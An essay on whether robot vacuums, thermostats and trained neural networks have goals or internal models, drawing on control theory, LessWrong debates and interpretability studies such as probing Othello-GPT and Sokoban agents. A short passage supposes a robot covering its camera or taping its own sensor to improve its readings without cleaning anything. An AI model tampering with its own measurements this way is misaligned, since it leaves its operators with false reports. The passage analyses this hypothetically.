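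That leaves the compass needle and the ball in a bowl. The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring independent variables in the system, and Bedau works through several versions of the requirement. Requiring at least two independent variables excludes the simple pendulum, but not a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. Requiring two independent forces that restore the resting state excludes the rubber-band pendulum, but not one with a steel weight above a magnet. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated as well excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles that keep a mammal's blood at about 90% water, since each responds only to the blood and not to the other.

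Bedau concludes that no purely descriptive condition will work and that an account of goals has to mention value. This may well be right for living things, which can flourish or die. But a vacuum's goal would then depend on what is good for its owner, because a clean floor does the vacuum no good.

### The test for the controlled variable

Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, complained that the arguments about inner purposes, including the 1943 paper and some of his own, were all qualitative and had not settled anything. Powers, an American control theorist, proposed a procedure for finding a controlled variable by experiment. An observer who does not know what a machine is for can carry it out as follows:

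1. Guess a variable that the machine might be holding steady.
2. Work out how much some disturbance would change that variable if nothing controlled it.
3. Apply the disturbance.
4. Compare the actual change with the predicted one. If the variable changes as much as predicted, or more, drop the guess and try another. If it changes much less, check that the machine's own action is what opposed the disturbance.
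5. Block the machine's sensing of the variable. If the machine was controlling it, the protection should disappear.

Suppose a thermostat is set to 65°F on a day when it is 50°F outside, and a candle beneath it keeps the air there 5 degrees warmer than the rest of the room. To test whether the thermostat controls the room's temperature, we can predict how much the candle would change that temperature if nothing controlled it. One candle would hardly change it, so we predict that the room will stay at about 65°F. The room actually cools to 60°F, a larger change than predicted, so the thermostat does not control the room's temperature.

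The next guess is the temperature of the air beside the thermostat. If nothing controlled this temperature, the candle would raise it from 65°F to 70°F, but it stays at 65°F because the furnace runs less. The last step is to disconnect the sensor and leave the furnace running as much as it did before the candle was there. The air beside the thermostat then warms to 70°F. As with the thermostat beside the fire, the controlled variable is the temperature at the sensor.

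An observer who did not know that a room had a thermostat would be puzzled to find that lighting a candle made the room colder, and studying the candle more closely would not explain why.

The last step also separates the thermostat from the ball in a bowl. You can disconnect a thermostat's sensor without changing the furnace, but you can't stop the ball from "sensing" its position without changing the bowl or gravity, because the slope that responds to the ball's position also pushes it back. With this step, an engineer knows what to look for and doesn't need to know whether the outcome is good for anybody. It isn't the general definition of goals that Nagel hoped to give.

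The procedure supports the owner's view of the Roomba with the dirt sensor. We first guess that the Roomba controls the cleanliness of the room, then test the guess by sprinkling a little fine dust in a corner it has finished. If nothing controlled the room's cleanliness, the dust would stay until the vacuum happened to pass that way again. The owner's description leads us to expect this, because the machine can't detect the dust from elsewhere and the dust there wouldn't make it run longer.

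Another guess is that the vacuum controls whether there is heavy dirt on the floor beneath it. An observer can test this by pouring sand in its path. If an ordinary pass would pick up half the sand, but the vacuum goes over the patch repeatedly until hardly any is left, its own action has opposed the disturbance. To check, the observer can cover the dirt sensor with tape and pour out more sand. The vacuum should now make one ordinary pass and leave half the sand behind.

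We could still ask whether the vacuum controls the dirt on the floor or only the sensor's reading. To find out, we could drip a little sand straight into the intake while the vacuum is on a clean floor. If it works on that patch as though it were filthy, its actions depend on the reading, and floor dirt matters only because it normally causes the reading.

When two variables normally change together, a system will seem to control both until someone varies them separately. Mindreadings' *Just Following Instructions* demonstrates this with people who are told to control the size of a disk shown with other disks. As long as the other disks stay the same, the participants appear to control its size. When the other disks vary, their responses show that they were controlling the relationship between the disks. They had not disobeyed, since they could not perceive the disk's size independently of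 its surroundings. An instructor who checked only the constant display would have missed this, just as a homeowner who never puts a candle under the thermostat would not notice that it controls the temperature at its sensor rather than the temperature of the room.

### When the sensor and the world come apart

A machine can respond only to what it senses, directly or by inference. LessWrong's best-known example of the problem this causes is the imaginary robot in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (Yvain, 2011). The robot moves forward, scans the scene with its camera, fires a laser at any area whose blue level is above a threshold, and then moves on. Anyone watching would say its goal was to destroy blue objects.

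Yvain then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that produces a hologram of a blue object. Every time the robot enters the room, it ignores the projector and shoots the hologram, with no effect. Someone then fits a lens that inverts the colours the camera receives. The robot doesn't resist, and afterwards it shoots yellow objects and leaves blue ones alone. Yvain concludes that the robot just carries out its program and was never minimizing anything, and that the goal of destroying blue objects belonged to the people who built it.

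Yvain is right that the number of blue objects in the world is not the robot's controlled variable, since the robot stops shooting blue objects once the lens is on. But a critic argued that the robot is still a control system, and that a hologram is just a disturbance it can't overcome. The test gives the critic some support if the variable is the blueness that the camera registers. With or without the lens, a shot that destroys its target lowers that reading. If the target is still in view on the next sweep and still looks blue, the robot fires again. This is a crude feedback loop with only one kind of action, so it seems too strong to say that the robot isn't minimizing anything. A claim that it has a goal about the objects themselves would be much harder to justify.

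Wei Dai, whose question started the 2009 thread, suggested a variation on the robot in the comments. This robot represents the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour, and gives negative utility to the existence of blue cells. The real world is not a grid of coloured cells, and commenters disagreed about what the robot wants. One thought that it wants to see less blue, so altering its camera would work just as well. Another thought that it wants to take whichever action would, according to its current model, leave the fewest blue cells in the world.

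These two answers predict different behaviour. Suppose the robot learns that it can put a cap over its camera. If it chooses actions to reduce the amount of blue it expects to see, it will use the cap. If it chooses them to reduce the number of blue cells it expects to exist, the cap is useless, because covering the camera doesn't change the cells.

A thermostat never tampers with its sensor, but only because it can do nothing except switch the furnace on and off. The hypothesis-testing vacuum has far more options and could easily put tape over its own dirt sensor. It would do this if it pursued a low reading, but if it pursued a clean floor, it would remove any tape it found there.

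SforSingularity imagined something closer to the second kind, since the machine considers whether the signal from its wheels might be misleading. It still depends on sensors, but it can check one against another. To find out which outcome it pursues, we would have to give it a chance to improve a reading without improving the floor.

### Utility functions for everything

Some people would skip the experiments and describe the vacuum as a utility maximizer. In the exchange about the Roomba's purpose, one commenter claimed that thermostats and any agent whose behaviour a computer could reproduce can be described this way.

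The claim is true, but for an uninteresting reason. Let *h* stand for everything that the machine has sensed so far, and let π(*h*) be the action that it then takes. Define the utility of an action *a* as

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if *a* = π(*h*), and 0 otherwise.

The machine always takes the action with the highest utility because we assigned the highest utility to whatever it does. By the same method, we can describe a brick as maximizing utility by lying still.

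The commenter's opponent asked for the thermostat's utility function and a demonstration that the thermostat's construction makes it choose the best available action. The commenter answered that Pythagoras's theorem is also a tautology but is still useful. The comparison fails because the theorem lets us calculate the third side of a right-angled triangle from the other two, whereas to write down *U* we must already know what the machine does in every situation. A machine with three possible actions in each of ten situations could behave in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways, and each has a function of this kind that fits it perfectly. Learning that a machine maximizes some such function therefore doesn't rule out any of them.

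A utility function becomes informative when we restrict what it can depend on. Suppose we say that a vacuum's utility is minus the number of grams of dirt left on the floor at the end. If cleaning the left side of a room first would leave 5 grams and cleaning the right side first would leave 3, the vacuum should start on the right. If we move the dirt so that starting on the left would leave only 2 grams, it should start on the left. If we replace the suction unit with a can of spray paint, it should stop spraying as soon as it can detect what is happening. These predictions could be wrong, and the last one is wrong for the simple vacuum, which keeps spraying.

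A third commenter argued that knowing a thermostat's utility function is of little use, even if the function is genuine. Knowing people's motives is helpful because it narrows down the many things they might do. A thermostat can do only a few things, so it is just as easy to remember its rule. By this reasoning, a goal would be most useful for predicting the hypothesis-testing vacuum. Its owner couldn't list everything it might do to get back to the floor, but could still predict that it would end up there.

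### How easily people see goals

People readily see goals in moving objects, which can mislead anyone who judges a robot vacuum by watching it. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a disk moving in and around a rectangle with an opening in its side, and asked them only to write down what happened. One student described the film almost entirely in terms of geometry, while the others described the actions of living things, usually people.

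Infants seem to do something similar. Gergely, Nádasdy, Csibra and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the Intentional Stance at 12 Months of Age*, repeatedly showed one-year-olds a small circle that jumped over a barrier to reach a large circle. They then removed the barrier and showed the small circle either making the same jump or going straight to the large circle. Infants tend to look longer at what they do not expect, and these infants looked longer at the jump, even though they had already seen it many times. Another group, which had first seen the jump when the barrier was not in the way and there was no reason to jump, showed no such difference. The first group therefore seems to have expected the circle to reach its goal by the most direct route available.

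In a later experiment, Csibra (2008, *Goal Attribution to Inanimate Agents by 6.5-month-old Infants*) showed infants a plain moving box. The infants treated the box as having a goal if it slightly varied its route to the target. Csibra concluded that such variation is the most important behavioural cue for recognizing that something pursues a goal, and that it need not look like a person or an animal.

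A robot vacuum constantly gives the impression of purpose, because it turns away from chair legs and never crosses the room the same way twice. But a simple vacuum would do this in an empty flat with a spotless floor, or with a can of paint inside it. The impression of purpose is a good reason to guess at a controlled variable, but it can't replace the rest of the test. It helps to write down what should happen if the guess is wrong before switching the vacuum on, because afterwards almost anything it does may look like part of a plan.

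## Deciding what counts as a model and looking for one inside

An observer can find a machine's controlled variable without opening it. To find out whether the machine has a model, we have to decide what would count as one and then look inside.

In 2009, before the Roomba thread, SilasBarta and Kennaway argued at length on LessWrong over whether a thermostat contains a model. They agreed about every part of the thermostat and what it does, but disagreed about what "model" means. Whether we can infer a mind from a clean floor depends on that meaning. Under a very weak definition, it is easy to show that a vacuum has a model, but having one is then no reason to think that the vacuum has beliefs.

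### Three definitions

SilasBarta defined a model by correlation. On this definition, a controller has a model of its surroundings if the two have mutual information, which means that you can describe the surroundings in a shorter message if you already know the state of the controller. In symbols, with *C* for the controller and *E* for its environment,

*I*(*C*; *E*) = *H*(*E*) − *H*(*E* | *C*).

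Here *H*(*E*) is the average number of bits, or answers to well-chosen yes/no questions, needed to describe the environment, and *H*(*E* | *C*) is the number still needed once you know the controller's state. Suppose a room is equally likely to be at any of the 16 whole-number temperatures from 55°F to 70°F. Identifying the temperature takes four bits. If the thermostat's reading always narrows the temperature to two possibilities, one more bit identifies it, so the thermostat and the room share three bits. By this definition the thermostat has a model of the room, if we count the sensor as part of the thermostat.

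The definition is exact and allows for degrees, but almost everything satisfies it. A brick on a windowsill is warmer on sunny days, so it shares information with the weather. In Reichenbach's example of a theatre troupe, the leading man's illness shares information with the leading lady's, but it is not a model of hers.

Kennaway defended a stricter, structural definition, in which a model is a set of quantities inside the machine that relate to one another as the corresponding quantities outside do. Kennaway's simulated walking robot contains such a model, but only of its own legs. Its program calculates where each foot is from the stored lengths of the limb segments and the sensed angles of the joints. The six-legged version had 44 simple controllers, each with an output proportional to its error. No number in the program stands for the simulated wind or the simulated hand that pushes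 the robot. People who watched the robot go round a hill to reach some food thought it had planned the route, although it had no information about the ground ahead.

A thermostat has only one reading, so it has very little structure to compare with the room's. Kennaway conceded that someone could call the bend in a thermostat's metal strip a model with one variable. But a thermometer has the same model and controls nothing. The thermostat is a controller because it also has a rule that turns the furnace on below one temperature and off above another, and nothing in the room corresponds to this rule.

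Another commenter objected that with enough freedom of interpretation, even a rock is a model of the universe. This is a problem for the structural definition. If a vacuum has ten scratches on its casing and the room has ten chairs, we can invent a code that translates the scratches into the chairs' positions. We can solve this by choosing the code first and then moving a chair. A stored map would change after the vacuum next ran into the chair, but the scratches would stay the same.

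The third definition also requires that the machine can run the structure to predict something it is not currently sensing. For example, a thermostat's program might store the indoor and outdoor temperatures and a rule that the room loses a tenth of the difference each hour while the furnace is off. If the indoor sensor fails when it is 65°F inside and 45°F outside, the program calculates that the room will be at 63°F after an hour and 61.2°F after two. With a set value of 62°F, it would light the furnace during the second hour without any reading from the room. An ordinary thermostat could not do this, because it has no information about the room's temperature except the sensor's reading.

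Something inside a robot can match the structure of its surroundings without the robot using it. If someone glued an accurate floor plan inside a robot vacuum's casing, the distances on the plan would be proportional to the distances between the walls, but the vacuum would clean as before.

Some recent definitions in AI research resemble the use definition. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) requires a machine to have an internal model of the hidden state of its surroundings, how that state produces observations, and how the machine's actions change that state. But the term is no more settled than it was in 2009. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and adds that even a policy, just a rule for choosing actions, can be seen as implicitly containing a model of the world.

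The use definition is the most helpful for judging the vacuum. Jay's belief that Sally will be at the party is about another place and a future time. Much of what we believe is like this, and a machine whose internal states only register what is currently affecting its sensors could not have such beliefs. The correlation definition would count the vacuum as having a model, but only in the sense that the brick has one.

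### The designer's model

Several people in the 2009 dispute thought that a thermostat must have a model because someone needed one to design it. The designer has to know that the heating should come on when the room is too cold, and that the furnace is powerful enough. Kennaway agreed that the designer needs a model, but said that this model is in the designer rather than the thermostat. Designers can put a model into a machine, but the designers of ordinary thermostats and cruise controls do not.

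One critic replied that if you use a good model to write simple instructions and someone follows them blindly, your model is still partly responsible for the result. Kennaway answered that once a controller exists, its operation is screened off from the process that produced it. If you know exactly how a thermostat is built, learning how it was designed tells you nothing more about what it will do.

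They were answering different questions. The designer's model explains why so many thermostats work, but not what is inside this one. A thermostat assembled by luck from the same parts would behave the same way.

The critic also pointed out that people often act on conclusions they reached long ago. Someone who once worked out the quickest way to the station may walk it every morning without thinking, and we would still say that she knows where the station is. But if a street is closed, she can use what she knows about the town to find another way. A thermostat with a broken furnace has no comparable knowledge to use, because the designer's calculations are not in it.

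Others said that the thermostat's model was implicit. Kennaway replied that "implicit" here means "not". A commenter defended the word by defining an implicit model as one that, if a machine used it, would make the machine behave just as this one does. Describing a machine this way can help with repairs. Another commenter's mother had a van whose cruise control went wrong on steep descents, and a mechanic might sensibly say that the design assumes gentle hills. But that assumption describes the whole controller. The mechanic couldn't change the assumption without changing the controller, so an implicit model of this sort gives us nothing to look for inside.

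### The Watt governor

Philosophers have had much the same argument about the governor that James Watt designed for steam engines. An engine that drives several looms needs to run at about the same speed when someone attaches another. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle. Two hinged arms with metal balls at their ends hang from the spindle and swing outwards and upwards as it turns faster. A linkage connects the arms to the throttle valve, so the valve lets in less steam when they rise and more when they fall.

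Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, gives the equations. If *θ* is the angle of the arms from the vertical, *l* their length, *s* the spindle's speed of rotation and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, then

d²*θ*/d*t*² = *s*² cos *θ* sin *θ* − (*g*/*l*) sin *θ* − *r* d*θ*/d*t*.

The first term on the right comes from the rotation, which throws the arms outwards. The second comes from gravity, which pulls them down, and the third is friction. Once the arms have settled, *θ* no longer changes and the equation reduces to

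cos *θ* = *g*/(*ls*²).

For arms 40 cm long, a spindle speed of 57 turns a minute gives an angle of about 47°, and 67 turns a minute gives 60°.

Weinberger points out that the governor does not and could not keep the engine's speed constant, though people usually say it does. An extra loom makes the engine work harder, so it needs more steam. The valve lets in more steam only if the arms hang lower, and the arms hang lower only if the engine turns more slowly. The engine therefore runs slightly slower for as long as the extra loom is attached, as the car on cruise control does on a hill.

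In 1995, the philosopher Tim van Gelder used Watt's governor to suggest that minds might work without representations, meaning internal states that stand for something else. He contrasted it with an imaginary computational governor that would repeatedly measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, measure the steam pressure, calculate how far to adjust the valve, and adjust it. The computational governor would contain a symbol for the speed. In Watt's governor, the only candidate for such a symbol is the angle of the arms, and van Gelder gave four reasons for denying that it represents the speed.

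He observed that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replied that they rely on the idea without using the word. The speed of a flywheel cannot move a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to convert the speed into something that could. The first thing to tell someone who did not understand the governor would be that the arms register the speed.

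Van Gelder also argued that a correlation between the angle and the speed would not be enough to make one represent the other. Bechtel agreed, and added that something must use the correlated state. In the governor, the linkage uses the angle to move the valve. Bechtel's other example is a set of cells in the frog's retina that fire when small blobs move across the frog's view. We call them bug detectors rather than blob detectors because the frog uses their firing to catch bugs.

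Van Gelder's third reason was that the angle does not correlate properly with the speed, because the arms lag behind whenever the speed changes. The formula for cos *θ* does hold only after the arms have settled. But as Bechtel says, a representation can be wrong, and being late is one way of being wrong. Following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, he argues that an alarm for radiation leaks would still represent leaks even if all its alarms had been false.

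Van Gelder considered his deepest reason to be that the angle and the speed continuously determine each other, a relationship he thought too subtle to describe as representation. Bechtel saw no conflict, because a state can stand for a quantity and also help to change it.

Bechtel's argument is stronger, but it supports only a modest conclusion. If you held the arms up by hand, the valve would close even if the engine were running slowly, so the valve does respond to the arms' angle as a substitute for the engine's speed. But if you disconnected the spindle from the flywheel, the arms would drop, the valve would open and the engine would race. Nothing in the governor would still stand for the speed. The governor therefore satisfies the correlation definition, along with Bechtel's additional requirement of a user, but not the use definition. Bechtel calls this a very low-level representation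 and mentions the view that long-range planning needs something more, because a planner must deal with absent objects and events.

### Decoding, altering and disconnecting

Anyone can see the arms of a governor, but a machine that has learned through training may hold several thousand unlabelled numbers in its memory, and its builders may not know what any of them stands for. There are three main ways to find out.

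One way to look for a model inside a machine is to decode a variable from its memory. Researchers record the machine's internal numbers on many occasions, along with the true value of the variable, such as the position of a chair. They then train a separate program, called a probe, to predict the position from the numbers. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes the use of probes on Othello-GPT, a network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. The researchers trained the probes after the network's training had ended, so the probes could not affect what it had learned. The probes could predict the state of the board from the network's internal numbers, although the network had only received moves.

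Decoding alone proves little, because the machine may not use what the probe finds. A simple vacuum's battery runs down as the vacuum works, so a probe could use the battery's voltage to estimate how much of the floor has been covered. But the vacuum doesn't use the voltage to steer. A powerful probe may also compute something the machine doesn't. If the machine's memory contains a copy of a camera image, such a probe can find the chairs in the image even if the machine has never distinguished a chair from a wall. A successful probe therefore shows at most that the machine satisfies the correlation definition.

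A better test is to alter the internal state and see whether the behaviour changes to match. When researchers altered Othello-GPT's internal numbers to correspond to a different board, its predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on that board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network could not simply have been recalling similar games from its training.

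The alteration has to be selective, because scrambling a machine's memory can also change its behaviour. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) therefore requires the effect of an alteration to differ from the effects of no change, a random change and a change to the wrong variable.

The remaining method is to disconnect the sensors and see whether the machine still acts correctly. In Powers's test, disconnecting the sensor shows that a machine was controlling a variable, because the machine stops protecting it. Here we are looking for a machine that keeps working for a while, like the thermostat that calculates how fast the room is cooling. But a machine following a fixed routine will also keep working. To rule this out, we could put a table somewhere new, let the vacuum bump into it once and then disconnect the bumper. If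 the vacuum avoids the table on its next pass, and does so wherever we put the table, it must have stored the table's position.

A system can pass one of these tests and fail the others. *Compact but Moving* (2026) distinguishes finding which internal directions a network uses from finding a state that preserves everything the network needs to predict the relevant futures. A robot vacuum might store and use the table's position but keep no record of which way the door opens.

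### Maps in the memory of blind agents

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, applied tests of this kind to simulated robots that had to find their way through virtual copies of real houses without cameras or touch sensors. Each robot was an upright cylinder 20 cm wide that could move forward 25 cm, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It received the coordinates of a target and kept track of how far it had moved and turned. Training rewarded it for getting closer to the target and for reaching it, and no part of its network was designed to hold a map.

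In houses that were new to them, the agents reached the target 95.1% of the time. Wijmans and colleagues compared them with a "Bug" algorithm, similar to the simple vacuum, which heads straight for the target and follows any wall it hits until it gets to the other side. Their version of the Bug also received perfect advice about whether to go left or right at each wall, and it always reached the target, so the agents' success rate does not show that they had maps. But the agents took shorter routes. On a scale where 100% means always arriving by the shortest path, they scored 62.9% and the Bug 46%.

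The agents depended on memory. When the researchers limited them to their most recent observation, they almost never reached the target. Their performance improved as they were allowed to remember more steps, up to about a thousand, in which they travelled 89 metres on average. They had also learned to detect collisions without a touch sensor. A probe applied to an agent's memory could detect with 98% accuracy whether the agent's last move had ended in a collision, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe was still 96% accurate when it used only ten of the 3,072 numbers in the memory.

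To find out what else the memory contained, the researchers let one agent travel from a starting point to a target, then copied its final memory into a second agent at the starting point. The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0%, and it skipped detours the first agent had made. It did equally well when travelling from the target back to the start, so the memory was not just a list of moves to repeat.

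The memory itself accounts for only about 13 points of the 22-point increase from 62.9% to 85.0%, which is still substantial. A second agent that started with an empty memory, or with one from an untrained network moved along the same path, scored about 13 points lower than one that started with the trained agent's memory. The researchers had also trained the second agent to use the memories it received. The result therefore shows that the memory held information in a form that a similar network could learn to use, but it doesn't show that the first agent used it in the same way.

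Wijmans and colleagues also trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from an agent's memory, showing where there was open floor. They scored each plan by dividing the area where it overlapped with the true plan by the total area the two covered. The average was 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for untrained ones. The decoder often got places right that the agent had never visited. For example, if the agent had walked along one wall, the decoder would draw a parallel wall, as in a corridor. But some of this must have come from the decoder itself, which had learned what houses are usually like.

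The maps were incomplete, and decoders had more trouble recovering where an agent had been while it wandered off in a loop and came back. The researchers found no conclusive evidence of decodable maps in agents that also had a depth camera. They conjecture that a camera allows simpler strategies, so training does not have to produce a map. If so, a robot vacuum with better sensors might be less likely to have a map of this sort than one that has to feel its way around.

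These agents had an easier task than a robot in a real house. The simulation left out the small random errors in a real robot's movements, and the researchers erased the agents' memories after each journey. Still, the agents add to Kennaway's point that a designer can have a model without putting it in the machine, because they show that a machine can also acquire a map that no designer put there. Reading a trained vacuum's specifications is therefore not enough to find out what it contains.

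### Plans in a puzzle-playing agent

Unlike a map, which represents only how things are, a plan also represents how they will be after the machine has acted. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a puzzle impossible to solve. The network was "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no separate component for predicting the effects of its moves.

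Bush and colleagues guessed that if the network planned, it would keep track of two things for each square: the direction from which it would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either could be "never". For each, they trained a simple probe on only the 32 numbers that a layer of the network held for that square. For comparison, they trained other probes on the puzzle as the network received it. The probes trained on the network's internal numbers did far better, so most of the computation needed to predict the network's moves had happened in the network rather than in the probes.

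The decoded directions usually formed paths from boxes to targets. Some paths grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and the network sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before its first move, the decoded plans became more accurate while it waited.

They then altered the plans. They designed puzzles with a short route and a long one, where the network normally took the short one. To make it take the long one, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the numbers for squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the square where the long route began. They counted a success only if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. As a control, they made changes of similar size using probes with random weights. The table shows the success rates for 200 puzzles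 with two routes for the player and 200 with two routes for a box.

| Layer altered | Player's path: trained probe | Player's path: random probe | Box's path: trained probe | Box's path: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random changes sent the player the long way about three times in ten, which shows why controls are necessary. Changes made with the trained probes did so much more often, and since they marked only the first square of the long route, the network had to find the rest itself. This is good evidence that the network used the decoded plans, and much better evidence than its skill at Sokoban, which could have come from a large collection of learned rules of thumb.

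The result also meets most of the use definition's requirements, because the network's internal states represented box movements that had not happened yet and guided its choice of moves. However, the researchers had to repeat the "never" alteration at every step, so they did not show that a single change would carry through the rest of the plan. Most of their evidence came from one game, although they also report signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man. They leave open whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in any kind of environment.

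### Newer tests of learned models

More recent work often starts with networks built to predict. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, examined two of them, IRIS and DIAMOND, which had learned to simulate the video games Breakout and Pong. Simple probes could decode the score and the positions of objects, and more flexible probes did only slightly better. When Zhang shifted the internal states in the directions the probes had found, the networks' predictions changed accordingly. Finding a model of Pong in a network trained to predict Pong is not surprising, but it is interesting that two quite different designs both came to represent the game's objects in a fairly simple form.

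According to *RolloutFaith* (2026), existing tests do not change an internal state once and then follow the effect through the predictions that the network goes on to make by itself. Some of them check whether a network's predictions stay consistent when part of a scene is hidden and then revealed, or whether they correctly show the results of commanded actions. Suppose we move the ball in a Pong network's internal state slightly to the left. If the network runs a model of the game, the ball should continue from its new position, bounce off the paddle at a different point and follow a different path afterwards. If the ball is back on its old path a moment later, we have changed only the picture, and the network must be tracking the ball somewhere else.

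### Robots without a central model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots that worked without the kind of model these tests look for. Earlier robots typically had one component that built a model of the room from sensor data, another that used the model to plan and a third that carried out the plan. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, instead divided the control system into many activities that ran in parallel. Each had its own connection to sensors and motors and communicated very little with the others. His robots operated unsupervised in ordinary offices.

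One robot from Brooks's laboratory collected empty drink cans at night. One part of its control system made it wander and another kept it from bumping into furniture. When its camera detected something shaped like a can, the robot drove to it. The arm monitored the wheels and reached out when they stopped turning, without a signal from a central planner that the robot had arrived.

So a robot can cross an office, avoid the furniture and find what it was built to find without anything that resembles a map. This undermines any argument that a vacuum must have a map because it gets around well. But the can collector was very unreliable. A critic writing in 1998 could find no record that it had ever completed the whole task without a mistake, and said that no later robot of this design had matched it. Other engineers found that the activities interfered with one another, so even a small change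 could mean redesigning the whole controller. These problems suggest that doing without a central model becomes harder as the task gets more complicated, though they don't prove that the lack of one was to blame.

Brooks's title also overstates his view. A later historical review, also titled *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his complaint that critics thought he opposed all representation of the world. He rejected only the traditional schemes, in which a robot keeps an objective list of individual objects and tracks each one over time. A robot without such a list may still have internal states that stand for things, as the governor's arms stand for speed.

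In the can collector, stationary wheels stood for a can within reach. Normally this worked, because the wheels stopped only when the robot had reached a can. But if someone had jammed the wheels in an empty corridor, the arm would presumably have reached for a can that was not there.

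## Whether good control proves that a model is present

Brooks's can collector crossed offices without a central model, but it was unreliable. Perhaps a machine that controlled its surroundings well would have to have a model. If someone could prove this, we could infer that a robot vacuum has a model from how well it cleans, without examining its insides. Since 1970, several researchers have proved theorems that seem to justify this inference. But they mean different things by "model" and by good control, and some of the theorems support much less than the papers' titles suggest.

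### The good regulator theorem

The best known of these theorems comes from Ashby, whose table game showed how many responses a regulator needs, and the engineer Roger Conant. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, measured a regulator's success by the entropy of its outcomes,

*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*),

where *p*(*z*) is the probability of outcome *z*. The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it grows as the outcomes become more varied. A regulator is optimal if no other regulator could achieve a lower entropy.

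Suppose a vacuum has three settings and meets three kinds of floor, with the results in this invented table.

| Floor (how common) | Low suction | High suction | Brush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiles (1/2) | clean | clean | dusty |
| Rug (1/4) | dusty | clean | clean |
| Wood (1/4) | clean | scratched | scratched |

A regulator here is any rule that gives the probability of each setting on each floor. Conant and Ashby first prove a lemma: on any one floor, all the settings that an optimal regulator uses lead to the same outcome. Suppose half the floors a vacuum meets are tiled, and it always gets the others, rug and wood, clean. On tiles it uses low suction half the time, which cleans them, and the brush half the time, which leaves them dusty. Its floors then end up clean with probability 3/4 and dusty with probability 1/4, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits. If it used the brush on only a quarter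 of the tiled floors, the probabilities would be 7/8 and 1/8, and the entropy would fall to 0.54 bits. Whenever a regulator uses two settings on the same floor that lead to different outcomes, we can lower the entropy by shifting some probability to the setting with the more common outcome, or to either setting if the outcomes are equally common. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes settings in this way.

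An optimal regulator can still use different settings on the same floor if they lead to the same outcome, such as low and high suction on tiles. But we can pick one setting for each floor and drop the others without changing any result. This leaves a function from floors to settings, for example low suction on tiles and wood and high suction on the rug. Conant and Ashby conclude that the actions of the simplest optimal regulator are a function of the system's state, and they call such a regulator a model of the system.

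Conant and Ashby's theorem is much weaker than the title of their paper suggests. A vacuum that tosses a coin between low and high suction on tiles does just as well as one that always uses the same setting there, but it isn't a model in their sense because the type of floor doesn't determine its setting. Conant and Ashby accept this and call such regulators unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) object in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the theorem therefore covers only some good regulators. The function from floor to setting also need not preserve much about the floor. In the vacuum example, the function assigns the same setting to tiles and wood, and it contains nothing about what will happen next.

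In a home without rugs, the vacuum could leave the suction on low all the time. Every floor would be clean and the entropy would be zero, so a vacuum whose switch had jammed on low would count as a model of the floors. Richens, Abel and colleagues make the same criticism in *General agents contain world models* (2025), that the function may assign the same action to every state. A constant setting carries no information about the floor, so the jammed vacuum doesn't satisfy even the correlation definition of a model, which a warm brick satisfies.

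Conant and Ashby also distinguished regulators that sense the cause of a disturbance from regulators that sense the error it produces. They called control by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior". In their example, a cow's brain increases heat production when the blood cools. But if someone blows ice-cold air past the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. Control by error can't reduce the entropy to zero, since it starts only after something has gone wrong.

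Thermostats and cruise controls are therefore of the inferior kind. But control by error has an advantage when nobody knows what the disturbances will be. A cruise control also compensates for headwinds, which a controller that sensed only the slope of the road would not. If a vacuum meets problems its designers never thought of, a sensor that measures the floor after cleaning might be more useful than many sensors for particular causes.

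### The internal model principle

In 1976, the control theorists Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham proved a more demanding result about error-driven controllers, a version of the internal model principle for linear systems. Roughly, if a controller completely cancels a class of disturbances, and still does so when the properties of the system it controls change slightly, it must contain a copy of the law by which those disturbances change.

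Kennaway's integrating controller, with d*O*/d*t* = *k*(*R* − *P*) and *P* = *O* + *D*, is the simplest example. Suppose the set value *R* is 0 and the disturbance *D* stays at 5. To cancel the disturbance, the controller must keep its output at −5 while the error is zero. The integrator can do this, but a controller whose output is proportional to the error can't. A constant disturbance satisfies d*D*/d*t* = 0, and when the error is zero, the integrator's output satisfies the same equation, d*O*/d*t* = 0. In this sense, the integrator contains a model of constant disturbances.

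The same integrator can't fully cancel a disturbance that grows. If *D* rises by 2 units per second, *O* must fall by 2 units per second, and with *k* = 100 the integrator does this only while the sensed value is 0.02 too high. Removing that error requires a second integrator. To fully cancel a disturbance that oscillates at a fixed frequency, the controller needs a part that can oscillate at that frequency by itself.

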